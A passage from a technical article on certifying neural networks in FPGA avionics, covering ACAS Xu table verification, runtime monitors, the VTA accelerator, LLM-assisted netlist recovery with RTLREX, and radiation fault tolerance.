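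Compression matters more for a full ACAS Xu table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of it would cover about 1.2 billion situations. Even at one byte per situation, one part would not fit into 512 megabytes. Nobody yet knows how many of those situations a small network would get right, so the study shows how to guarantee correct advice more convincingly than it shows a saving in memory.

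### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so the system in the German study rounds measurements to the nearest one before it consults the table or the network. The horizontal distance grid goes from 40,000 feet straight to 48,000, so an intruder at 44,500 feet is treated as 3,500 feet further away than it is. The grid is much finer at close range, with steps of 25 feet for the first 100 feet. Grid directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift a direction by up to 4.5 degrees.

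The system is therefore guaranteed to give the table's advice for the nearest grid point, which may not be the best advice for the aircraft's actual position. For positions between grid points, the original table-based systems instead interpolate the scores of the surrounding points. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest grid point also gave effective advice, which is reassuring but much weaker than a proof.

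An earlier study of safety nets, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021), did cover the space between the points. It divided the situations into boxes with table entries at their corners. For each box, verification tools tried to prove that the network could give only advice found at its corners. If the corner entries are "weak left" and "strong left", the network may give either anywhere in the box, but it may not advise a right turn. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. A fast approximate tool settled many boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, ran for two to three days on the rest.

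To keep the work manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet a second and considered only intruders with no vertical separation. This left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes, defined by distance, direction and heading. Including all the speeds would have meant about 36.8 million. The German study checks every entry in its tables, for every time and previous advisory, but its guarantee holds only for those entries. An engineer who doesn't want to round the network's inputs to table entries needs to check boxes instead. If the inputs are rounded, checking the entries covers everything the network will do, and the remaining question is whether the grid is fine enough.

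### What would need rechecking on an FPGA

The German study is about fitting collision avoidance into the memory of existing avionics, and none of it ran on an FPGA. ACAS X needs only one decision a second, and on a workstation processor the safety nets took about 20 microseconds per decision for the horizontal system and 46 for the vertical one.

If engineers compiled these networks, quantisation would be the first step to invalidate the results. A network may score "weak left" at 0.51 and "weak right" at 0.49, and rounding the weights could reverse the order. The advice in the old store would still be correct, but the store would lack the entries that only the quantised network gets wrong. Engineers would have to run the quantised network on every entry and build a new store. If the share of wrong entries in the vertical system rose from 2.23 to 3 percent, the store would grow by about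 a third and the advice would be as correct as before.

They would then have to show that the circuit gives the same answers as the quantised network. They could prove this with an equivalence checker or test the finished chip on all 38,632,865 entries of both systems. At 10 microseconds per entry, the test would take about six and a half minutes. It would also expose errors from place-and-route and the bitstream, which a proof that ends at the netlist would miss.

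Such a test would still miss some faults. If the circuit has registers, engineers would also have to show that every decision starts from the same internal state. A signal that arrives just in time in the laboratory may arrive too late in a hot avionics bay. Radiation can change the FPGA's configuration after the test.

The logic around the networks would also need checking. It has to round the measurements to grid points, choose the right network for the time and previous advisory, and search the store. If the rounding circuit picks the wrong grid point, the system will give advice meant for a different situation, and a test that feeds grid points directly to the networks will not reveal the error. Directions are a likely source of errors because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but separate points on the grid. Rounding only requires comparing numbers with fixed limits, so people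 can write this circuit by hand and review it line by line.

Building every weight into the logic would probably be impractical. AXOL1TL uses about nine LUTs per weight, and at that rate the 40 horizontal networks would need about 7.5 million LUTs. Each decision can take up to a second, so designers could use hls4ml's slower Resource strategy instead.

### An exact circuit without a network

Boniol and colleagues put collision-avoidance logic on an FPGA using binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. A decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input bits, with branches merged where they continue in the same way. For the rule (*x* AND *y*) OR (*y* AND *z*), it is better to test *y* first, because if *y* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *x* and *z* are. Large regions of the advisory table contain the same advice, so a good order of tests makes the diagram very compact.

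Each diagram takes up between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for each table, and the diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables. The researchers generated C code from the diagrams, checked it against every table entry, and used HLS to turn the largest diagram into a circuit. The circuit took 1.4 microseconds per query on average and never more than 2.2. It used less than 2 percent of the chip's logic blocks but more than 70 percent of its on-chip memory.

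The generated code has about 1.5 million lines, so nobody will read it either. But engineers can check properties of the diagram directly and get a concrete counterexample whenever a property fails. For this application, a decision diagram seems a better choice than a network with a safety net, at least for a single intruder. The diagrams keep only the final advice. Like the German safety nets, they discard the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose a manoeuvre when several aircraft are nearby.

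### Whether the table itself is safe

A system that reproduces the table perfectly also reproduces its errors. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved a theorem that identifies the positions in which a piece of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They then examined a version of the real ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem.

Advice can also look reasonable at each moment and still lead to a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 early networks together with equations for the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight ahead. They worked backwards from situations in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart at the same height, and usually found an encounter that led there in under a minute.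 In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

Some of these cases are hard to find by random simulation. When the two aircraft started at different heights, Bak and Tran's simulations produced about one such near collision in 21 million encounters. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so the fault could lie in them or in the table they imitate.

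Bak and Tran did prove one version safe, with rounded inputs and the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They note that a system with rounded inputs "behaves like a large lookup table", which makes such analysis possible for a network of any size. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved that simpler horizontal and vertical networks avoid collisions if the aircraft's movements stay within certain limits. A safety case for ACAS X would need proofs like these as well as a comparison with the table.

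### Cameras have no complete table

The main objection to safety nets is that they don't help with the tasks for which people most need neural networks, such as interpreting images. The number of possible colour images of 320 by 320 pixels, with eight bits for each colour, has about 740,000 digits. Rounding the colours would still leave far more images than the 38.6 million entries in the German study. Even if engineers could run a network on every image, they would have no list of correct answers to compare with the results.

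This objection is right, and it limits what safety nets can guarantee in an aircraft. The German study assumes that both aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. If a camera had to find the intruder instead, a second network would estimate its distance and direction, and the safety net would give the table's advice for that estimate even if it was wrong. Separating the two tasks still helps, because engineers can check the choice of manoeuvre completely and focus their remaining doubts on the camera.

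For functions without a table, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a small program or circuit that checks the network's output during operation and intervenes if it breaks a rule. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes such a monitor for learned components, and the system switches to a safe alternative when the monitor detects unsafe or unexpected behaviour. People write the monitor's rules, so reviewers can trace them to requirements.

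*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a test of such a monitor on a network that recognises objects for a self-driving car. The researchers wrote rules about how the network's detections should behave over time. In one violation, a pedestrian close to the car suddenly disappeared from the network's output without leaving the monitored area. In 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed 31 times without giving any sign, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios.

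With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79 percent. The researchers attribute the two misses to a gap in their rules, not to a fault in the monitor. This explanation is not very reassuring for a safety engineer, because a reviewer is likely to overlook a missing rule. But the gap is easier to correct than a similar one in a network, since the researchers can add a rule without changing the others.

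A monitor can also run on an FPGA and remain readable. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), engineers wrote rules for the uncrewed aircraft superARTIS in a language designed for monitoring, and a tool turned the rules into a circuit. The tool also calculated in advance how much of the chip the monitor would need. As with a compiled network, the circuit was generated, but it was generated from a short, readable description of what it should do.

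Unlike a safety net, a monitor covers situations that nobody has tested, but it can detect only the errors its rules describe. It also can't supply the correct output, so the system needs a safe fallback. A car can brake, but an aircraft still needs a course to fly after the monitor rejects its collision-avoidance advice. A monitor that checks only the network's output can detect when a pedestrian disappears from it, but not when the network never detected the pedestrian. Catching that failure requires a second source of information, such as radar.

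## Keeping an instruction layer: an open accelerator for avionics

An FPGA can run a neural network on an instruction-driven accelerator, a circuit that performs a few general operations, chiefly matrix multiplication. The circuit reads the network's weights from memory, along with a list of instructions that specify which numbers to multiply and where to put the results. Engineers can verify the circuit once and then load different networks into it as data. The instruction list resembles the short program that disappears when hls4ml or FINN compiles a network, so this design can reduce implementation opacity, but it does not change learned opacity.

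Much of the work on this approach for aircraft comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The tools that move a trained model onto its target hardware often change it, for instance by quantising some of the multiplications, and users see little of what happens. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) accepts this for mainstream products but calls it a "blocking point for highly safety-critical applications".

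### Removing TVM

The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open-source design for FPGAs. According to SIGARCH's *Tool Release* (2018), it began as an extension of TVM, a compiler that prepares neural networks for many kinds of hardware. TVM included the software that generated VTA's instructions.

Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, replaced TVM with a separate compiler for VTA. TVM transforms a network so many times that engineers struggle to trace an instruction back to a layer, and it gives them little control over the individual steps. The TVM project had also decided to drop VTA.

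The new compiler keeps TVM's memory layout and instruction order, but the team wrote it from scratch in Python. It saves the result of each transformation separately, so an engineer can check one step at a time. It writes the inputs, weights and instructions to separate files. The team extracted VTA's two simulators from the TVM project and changed them to accept these files directly.

### From a matrix multiplication to instructions

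VTA works beside an ordinary processor and shares its main memory. The processor sends VTA the address of the instructions. VTA copies the data into its own buffers, calculates the results, writes them back and signals that it has finished. In the default configuration, inputs and weights are 8-bit integers and sums are 32-bit integers. One step multiplies a row of 16 inputs by a 16 × 16 block of weights, which takes 256 multiplications.

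Each instruction is 128 bits long. Three bits give its type and four coordinate the parts of the accelerator. In a multiplication instruction, most of the others set the number of repetitions and how far to move through the buffers each time. Suppose VTA has to multiply a 16 × 16 matrix of inputs by a 16 × 16 matrix of weights and then apply ReLU. The compiler generates instructions for these operations:

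1. Reset the accelerator.
2. Copy the 16 rows of inputs to addresses 0 to 15 of the input buffer, and the block of weights to address 0 of the weight buffer.
3. Multiply each of the 16 rows by the block of weights and keep the results as 32-bit sums.
4. Apply ReLU by comparing every sum with zero.
5. Cut the results down to 8 bits and copy them to main memory.
6. End the run.

The third operation performs 4,096 multiplications with a single instruction. For larger matrices, the compiler adds zeros until the sides are multiples of 16, then divides the matrices into blocks. If the inputs are two blocks wide, VTA adds all the products from the left-hand block before those from the right-hand one. The instruction specifies this order.

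An auditor can also check the memory addresses, which count rows or blocks instead of bytes. For example, a 256-byte block of weights that starts at byte 8,192 has the address 8,192 ÷ 256 = 32.

### What the instructions reveal

Faure-Gignoux and colleagues tested the compiler on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The simulator counted 2,942 multiplication steps, and the same number can be calculated from the layer sizes. The first layer moves six filters of 5 × 5 pixels over an image of 32 × 32 pixels, which gives 28 × 28 = 784 positions. The compiler writes the 25 pixels at each position as one row. Each row needs two blocks and the six filters fit in one block, so the layer takes 784 × 2 × 1 = 1,568 steps.

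| Layer | Rows | Blocks across the inputs | Blocks across the outputs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 2 | 1 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 112 | 10 | 1 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | | | 2,942 |

If the compiler had left out a block or repeated one, the total would be different. An auditor can also follow the calculation, because the more detailed simulator shows the inputs, weights and sums in every clock cycle.

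However, the number of steps depends only on the sizes of the layers. A LeNet-5 trained to recognise clothing would use the same multiplication instructions in the same order, with a different file of weights. The instructions show which sums VTA calculates and when, but they can't show why the network classifies a certain image as a 7.

Reading the instructions also becomes impractical for larger networks. A follow-up paper, *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2026), describes compiling an object detector. The compiler first writes a short text file for each layer that VTA will run. The file for LeNet-5's third layer has about 20 lines, which specify a 1 × 400 input, a 400 × 120 table of weights, a multiplication and a comparison with zero. An engineer can easily compare this with the trained model. But the complete detector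 has between 6.3 and 10.8 million instructions, depending on how the compiler divides large matrices. At one instruction a second, reading the shortest version would take 73 days without a break. People can realistically review the layer descriptions and the compiler, and leave the instructions to a checking program.

The instructions don't cover the whole detector either. Of its 146 operations, 38 run on the ordinary processor because they need floating-point numbers, and the software that runs them needs its own review.

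In ten simulated runs with random inputs, the results matched a reference program bit for bit. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues had written this program from the mathematical definition of each operation. They had first tried ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks, as the reference, but up to 35 percent of the values differed, mostly by one, which they traced to its optimisations. Developers who have measured a detector's accuracy with ONNX Runtime should therefore measure it again with VTA's arithmetic.

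### What DO-254 and DO-178C would require

Faure-Gignoux and colleagues designed the compiler with DO-254 and DO-178C in mind, but they do not claim that VTA complies with either, and they leave formal verification of the circuit to future work. They also describe the bit-exact LeNet-5 result as proof that the compilation is correct, which is too strong because a simulation covers only the inputs tried.

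Still, the approach should suit the existing standards better than a compiled network does. People can write a complete requirement for a circuit that multiplies a row by a block of weights, and reviewers can trace the circuit's source code to that requirement. Engineers could also prove the circuit correct piece by piece, as researchers have done for the multiply-and-add unit of Gemmini, a similar accelerator.

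Such a proof for VTA would have to be based on the right source. High-level synthesis generates the FPGA version from C-like code, but the detailed simulator is generated from a separate description in the hardware language Chisel, so a proof about the Chisel version would not automatically apply to the chip.

An instruction layer also adds sources of error. A wrong address could make VTA use another layer's weights. If the four coordination bits are wrong, VTA may start multiplying before the data have arrived. The detailed simulation covered only the part of VTA that does the calculations, so it could not test this coordination.

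### ACETONE, the software counterpart

ACETONE turns a trained network into C code for an ordinary processor. The 2022 paper that introduced the tool, also titled *ACETONE*, sets two main goals. The code must compute the same function as the trained model, and engineers must be able to calculate its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) derive both goals from DO-178C. Their test networks include one for ACAS Xu.

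ONERA's *ACETONE* software has a C template for each type of layer and writes the layers out one after another, with a comment above each. A programmer can follow the resulting code in an ordinary debugger. Users following the instructions generate the code, compile it, run it on test inputs and compare its outputs with those of the training software. The example for ACAS Xu uses 1,000 inputs.

The implementation's outputs will usually differ slightly from the trained model's because of rounding. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how much difference is acceptable. One of the paper's networks estimates the weight of a helicopter. The trained model's largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so the implementation could add up to about 0.44 without exceeding the limit. A stricter measure of accuracy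 reduced this allowance to 0.008. If an implementation stays within the allowance, engineers don't have to repeat the model's accuracy tests on the target hardware.

For a second network, which calculates loads on the aircraft, the allowance was 0.015. ACETONE's code on an embedded processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. This result is very convincing for the 2,000 samples tested, but Valot and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a limit on the difference for all inputs. Engineers could use the same method for VTA or a compiled network.

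Software is slower, however. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) calculated a worst case of 29 billion clock cycles for an image network based on GoogLeNet, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles a second. Dividing the work among four processor cores reduced this by only 8 percent, because two early layers account for most of the time and have to run in sequence. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues nevertheless recommend processors for small and medium-sized networks, since they consider aviation "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators".

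### What engineers must verify again after retraining

The main practical advantage of an instruction layer such as VTA's is that engineers can change the weights by replacing a file. With hls4ml, new weights normally need a new bitstream, as *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) points out, so engineers have to repeat every check from synthesis onwards.

| Needs checking again? | Compiled network | VTA | ACETONE |
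|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the retrained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Match between model and implementation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit and its signal timing | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions or program | Has none | Only if layer sizes or scaling factors change | Yes, because the tool generates new code |

The work in the first row will often be the largest part, and it is the same on any hardware. The saving is therefore largest when many networks share one design. The 45 early ACAS Xu networks all have the same layer sizes, and each would need 88 multiplication steps on VTA. Apart from any scaling factors, they could all use the same instructions, each with its own file of weights.

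Designers can also build a dedicated circuit for a network but keep its weights in writable memory. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) describes one for a fusion experiment. It takes 5.28 microseconds per result, and its developers confirmed on the hardware that they could load new weights without resynthesising the circuit. An auditor can then compare the stored weights with the model, but the system also needs protection against loading the wrong weights.

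Stored weights can also save space. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) compares two versions of a network with 16,384 weights. The version with stored weights used 11,309 LUTs, while the one with fixed weights needed 170,502, more than three times as many as the chip has. The fixed-weight version needed about ten LUTs per weight, close to the figure for AXOL1TL. The stored-weight version must reuse its multipliers, so it presumably takes longer per result.

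### Timing, speed and power

VTA's timing should be predictable, like a compiled network's, because the compiler fixes the instructions in advance. In simulation, LeNet-5 took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at 650 MHz. That figure excludes copying data to and from main memory, where VTA may have to wait for the processor, and the processor's work between layers, which took up most of the simulation time for the object detector. A worst-case time for the whole system would have to include both, and Faure-Gignoux and colleagues have not calculated one. As of April 2026, they had not yet run the object detector on a real FPGA.

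With ACETONE, engineers can calculate worst-case execution times using an analysis program called OTAWA, but only for processors that OTAWA supports. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their code on an unsupported processor, so they calculated the worst-case times for a different one and could not compare them with the measured times.

A compiled network is much faster than the instruction-driven engine. In Umuroğlu's comparison, the fastest FINN circuit was more than 1,000 times as fast. That speed matters in a particle detector but hardly at all for collision avoidance.

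In an earlier Airbus-funded study, *FPGA-based Hardware Acceleration of Artificial Neural Network Inference* (2024), Rothhaupt, Meyerle and Kormann ran a small network on AI Engines, programmable processors built into some Xilinx chips. The network learned the outline of the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical figure. Each result took 15.7 microseconds in simulation, compared with 330 microseconds for the training software, TensorFlow, on a laptop, making the AI Engines about 21 times as fast.

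The comparison probably overstates the hardware's advantage. The network has about 2,400 weights, so a processor doing one multiplication per nanosecond would need 2.4 microseconds for them. Most of the 330 microseconds was therefore probably TensorFlow's overhead, which plain C code like ACETONE's would largely avoid.

Rothhaupt and colleagues kept the 32-bit floating-point numbers from training, so they did not have to quantise or retrain the network. Accuracy fell from 98.82 to 98.80 percent because the hardware read one function from a table of 1,024 values instead of calculating it. Keeping the floating-point numbers leaves one less transformation to verify, but the order in which they are added can affect the result.

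In the same year, *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) recommended fixed-point numbers for aviation for that reason. The goal was for every image to get the same answer as in the original 32-bit network. Versions quantised to 8 bits gave the same answer for only 85.8 percent of images on ResNet18, a common image network, and only 54.7 percent on a digit network. With 13 bits after the binary point and correct rounding, ResNet18 gave the same answer for every test image. It needed 21 bits if the hardware cut off the extra digits of each product instead of rounding.

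Geyer and colleagues also estimated that ResNet18 would process 1,106 images a second with fixed-point numbers, compared with 243 with floating-point numbers of sufficient precision. They based this on the number of arithmetic units that would fit on a large FPGA. VTA's default of 8 bits may be too coarse for networks that developers quantise only after training. For the object detector, Faure-Gignoux and colleagues configured VTA with 32-bit inputs and weights, which requires more memory and larger multipliers.

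None of these aviation studies measured power. An instruction-driven accelerator has to fetch its weights from memory, which uses energy that a circuit with built-in weights would save, but how much is still unknown for a real avionics network.

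## Recovering a readable description from a finished circuit: RTLREX

An auditor or accident investigator may have only the finished circuit to work from if the supplier has closed, lost the source or refused to release it. Several research groups have built tools that reconstruct HDL source from a netlist. In *RTLREX*, from November 2026, a language model proposes the source, and separate programs accept it only if they can prove that it matches the netlist.

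### How the tool finds a candidate

The language model does not have to guess from the list of gates. It can call tools that simulate the circuit on chosen inputs and fit a formula to the results:

*y* = (*c*₀ + *c*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*t*₂ + …) mod 2ʷ

Each *t* is an input number, the square of an input number, or the product of two input numbers. Each *c* is a whole number, and *w* is the number of output bits. The "mod 2ʷ" means results too large for the output wrap around.

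Suppose a circuit computes 6*x* + 3*y* + 2. With both inputs at 0 it outputs 2, which is the constant. Setting only *x* to 1 gives 8, so *x* contributes 6, and setting only *y* to 1 gives 5, so *y* contributes 3. Setting both to 1 gives 11, which equals 2 + 6 + 3, so the formula has no term for their product. Testing larger values of *x* and *y* rules out squared terms.

If no formula fits, the language model looks at the failures and chooses further tests. In one benchmark circuit, a sum of 511 added 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 subtracted 512. Because a signed ten-bit number can't exceed 511, the model concluded that the circuit stored the sum in that format. It corrected the source, which then passed the proof.

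### The polynomial check

Simulation tests only a sample of inputs, so RTLREX also requires an equivalence proof. The checker can report that the designs are equal, that they differ, or that the result is unknown, and a time-out counts as unknown. WolFEx, an earlier recovery tool, could report success if its checker ran out of time before finding a counterexample.

Ordinary equivalence checkers struggle with large multipliers. For circuits full of them, RTLREX rewrites the gates as arithmetic on 0 and 1, so that *a* AND *b* becomes *ab*, and *a* XOR *b* becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The paper's example is a half adder, which adds two one-bit numbers. Its sum bit is *s* = *a* XOR *b* and its carry bit is *c* = *a* AND *b*. The carry is worth 2, so the output as a number is

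*s* + 2*c* = (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) + 2*ab* = *a* + *b*.

If the proposed source also computes *a* + *b*, the difference is zero, so the circuit and the source agree on every input, and this is known without testing each one. If a faulty circuit used OR for the carry, the difference would be 2(*a* + *b* − 2*ab*), which is 2 whenever exactly one input is on.

For a large circuit, these polynomials can grow to millions of terms. RTLREX therefore first looks for small groups of gates that form adders and replaces each group with its short formula. It also processes the output bits in order of significance.

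### The staged proof

When a direct check is inconclusive, RTLREX divides the proof into smaller ones. For example, if the source multiplies *a* by *b* and uses the product in further calculations, the language model looks for wires in the netlist that seem to carry the product, and the checker proves that they always equal *a* × *b*. The checker then replaces the product in both designs with a new input, *t*, and proves that the remaining logic agrees for every value of *t*, including the real product.

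The second proof is stricter than necessary. For example, two four-bit numbers can never have a product of 17, but the remaining logic must still agree when *t* is 17. A correct candidate can therefore fail this step, and the tool then has to divide the proof differently.

The largest circuit in the benchmark has 91,584 gates, 830 input bits and 69 output bits. RTLREX recovered it as a sum of 13 products, with 13 multiplications and 12 additions. To prove that the netlist matched the source, the tool built an intermediate circuit that kept the netlist's early logic but rebuilt the final summation from plain adders. An ordinary equivalence checker could prove that the netlist matched the intermediate circuit because they shared most of their gates. The polynomial check then proved that the intermediate circuit matched the source.

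### Success rates and costs

The developers tested RTLREX on 30 netlists from a 2022 design contest and 100 complete truth tables from a 2026 contest. They also tested its language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the truth tables without the recovery tools.

| Test | Designs | Source proved equal | Source also readable as arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLREX on netlists | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| RTLREX on truth tables | 100 | 100 | 80 |
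| Language model alone on truth tables | 100 | 81 | 74 |

Two earlier tools, Hybrid-DATE and WolFEx, reportedly succeeded on 23 and 26 of the 30 netlists. The netlists average 6,913 gates, and the source that RTLREX recovered averages 16.6 penalty points on the contest's scale, which gives one point for each addition, multiplication or comparison.

The perfect score on the netlists depended on additional proofs, with their own time and memory limits, for 12 of the 30, because the standard checks settled only the other 18. On the truth tables, RTLREX took 179 seconds on average and the language model alone took 435.5 seconds, with a limit of ten minutes. Without the recovery tools, the model produced no source for 17 tables. One of its other answers was wrong, and one check was inconclusive.

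A proof of equality doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. For 20 of the truth tables, RTLREX produced only long Boolean formulas. In three cases, the language model alone wrote an almost correct formula and made it exact by listing the inputs for which it was wrong, but these exceptions explained nothing.

None of the 130 designs is a neural network accelerator. The closest are small dot products and low-precision functions such as the exponential. RTLREX also works only on circuits without registers, so an auditor would first have to cut a design like AXOL1TL's at its 424 registers and analyse the logic between them.

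### What recovery can and cannot return

Recovery could restore much of what the compiler removed from a network. Each neuron in AXOL1TL's first layer has 57 inputs, so if an auditor could find the wires that carry a neuron's sum, 58 tests would reveal its bias and all its quantised weights, even after the compiler had turned them into shifts and additions. The auditor could then rebuild a lost model file or check whether a chip contains the model that the authority approved.

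This works less well when a whole neuron fits into a LUT, because many sets of weights give the same truth table. A logic gate network has no weighted sums to recover, so the tool would probably return Boolean formulas, as it did for the 20 truth tables.

The recovered source would still be a list of multiplications by numbers that nobody chose. It would not contain the training examples or the reason one weight is 0.75 and another −0.5. The circuit doesn't contain the requirement either, and the same is true of hand-written logic. An investigator who recovered a three-out-of-four vote from the Wolf Creek valve controls would need the requirement to know that it should have been two out of four.

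Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that most work on netlists groups gates into registers and adders. The last step, working out what a recovered design is for, is largely unexplored, and so far human experts have done it by hand.

### From the chip to the netlist

RTLREX needs a netlist, but an outside investigator may have only the chip or its bitstream. FPGA vendors usually don't publish which bit in the bitstream controls which part of the chip. Researchers have worked out parts of these formats by building pairs of designs that differ in one element and comparing the resulting bitstreams. Newer vendor tools make this comparison harder because they give researchers less control over individual elements.

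Most modern FPGAs can also encrypt and authenticate the bitstream. This protects the design from copying and tampering, but prevents auditors without the key from reading it. Researchers have defeated the protection on some chips, but a certification process can hardly depend on that, and vendors often try to forbid such analysis in their licences.

According to Karadağ and colleagues, no publicly available, peer-reviewed tool can recover an arbitrary netlist from a bitstream. Two open-source projects, Project X-Ray and IceStorm, are usable but incomplete. Some papers claim to recover a bitstream format perfectly after testing designs as small as a three-bit adder. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers in their survey, mostly because the others had published too little code or data, or none.

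Errors at this stage also undermine the later proof, because if the recovered netlist has one wrong gate, RTLREX can produce source that matches the netlist but not the chip. Authorities can avoid most of these problems by requiring developers to deposit the netlist, the source and any decryption keys before approval.

### Checking which file is loaded

Engineers can confirm that a chip contains the approved design without understanding the bitstream. Many FPGAs let them read back the configuration and compare it bit by bit with a reference copy. They can also compare checksums, short numbers calculated from all the bits. The checksum has to be calculated from the bits on the chip, because a checksum of the file on the maintenance laptop shows only that the laptop has the right file.

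If the configurations match, all the evidence about the approved file, including its equivalence proofs and test results, applies to this chip. The comparison does not show whether the approved file was correct. It may also miss data that change during operation, such as the contents of registers and on-chip memory. A compiled network is therefore easier to check this way if its weights are built into the logic than if they are kept in on-chip memory.

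### When radiation changes the circuit

A matching configuration may later stop matching, because in an FPGA with static memory, a particle passing through the chip can flip a configuration bit. Engineers call this an upset. Upsets are most common in space, but Cora, Vacca and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators*, note that neutrons produced by cosmic rays in the atmosphere also cause them in aircraft.

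On a processor, an upset in a stored weight changes one number, perhaps from 5 to 69, but the processor still multiplies correctly. In an FPGA, an upset can change a LUT's truth table, disconnect a wire or join two signals that should be separate. Vacca, Cora and Sterpone (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, note that a single upset can persistently rewire the circuit.

This difference limits some of the newer remedies. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) describes a way to train networks so that software can estimate damaged weights from the undamaged ones. At a 5 percent increase in error, the method roughly doubled the time before the system had to reload a clean copy. It needs weights stored as numbers in memory, so it would not help a network whose weights are in the logic.

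Many upsets have no effect because they hit unused parts of the chip. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) examined a binarised network compiled with FINN and counted less than 20 percent of the configuration bits as essential to the design.

### A fault-injection test

Cora and colleagues studied upsets by flipping configuration bits in an instruction-driven accelerator, a grid of up to 14 × 14 multipliers with a small processor beside it. They added a self-test that runs during normal operation. Each column of the grid holds several weights, and sending a 1 to every multiplier in the column should produce their sum. As the weights load, separate accumulators calculate the same sum. If the weights are 3, −1, 4 and 2, both results should be 8, and a 9 from the grid indicates a fault. The test adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication.

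The researchers injected 20,000 faults, one at a time, while the accelerator ran networks that recognise digits, photographs and satellite images or detect satellite faults. The self-test caught about 94 percent of the injected faults. The processor then reloaded only the damaged part of the chip, which took about 14 milliseconds on one board, compared with almost 13 seconds for the whole chip.

Performance was worse when faults accumulated until something failed. In tests on essential bits, the system detected the problem and recovered in 72 to 76 percent of 1,000 runs. In another 19 to 21 percent, the network's result changed and the self-test missed it. For a safety case, these silent errors matter more than the 94 percent, because the system keeps running without responding to them.

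Compiled networks don't have a regular grid that can test itself in this way. Designers could add a checking neuron to each layer, with weights equal to the sums of the other neurons' weights. Its output before the activation function should equal the sum of theirs. The checking neuron would use extra logic and could itself suffer an upset.

Fault tests should also run on the real hardware. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (2025), Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues tested 14 networks on an FPGA board and found critical weaknesses that software-level tests had missed.

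### Rewriting and voting

The usual repair is scrubbing, or periodically rewriting the configuration while the system runs. Blind scrubbing rewrites it without looking for errors, while readback scrubbing first compares it with a reference. According to Cora and colleagues, AMD's standard scrubber takes 13 to 25 milliseconds to detect an error, depending on the chip. In 13 milliseconds, the CMS trigger receives about 520,000 collisions. A collision-avoidance system that makes one decision a second would usually have time for a repair between decisions.

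Scrubbing doesn't correct wrong results that have already reached a register or left the chip. Vacca and colleagues warn that a fault in the scrubber itself can lock up the device and force a restart that takes seconds.

Triplication prevents a single fault from reaching the output. The chip contains three copies of the circuit, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy has an independent probability *p* of failing before the next scrub, and the voter works, the probability that at least two fail is

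3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* at 1 percent, this is about 0.03 percent. If less frequent scrubbing lets *p* rise to 10 percent, it is 2.8 percent, almost 100 times as high. Voting hides the first fault but doesn't repair it, so *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) recommends combining triplication with frequent scrubbing.

Running three copies of a circuit and voting on their outputs takes more than three times the area and power of one copy. AXOL1TL uses only 4.3 percent of its chip's LUTs, so three copies would easily fit, but three copies of many larger accelerators would not. Engineers also have to check that the synthesis tool hasn't merged the copies to save space. Voting can't correct a mistake that the network learned.

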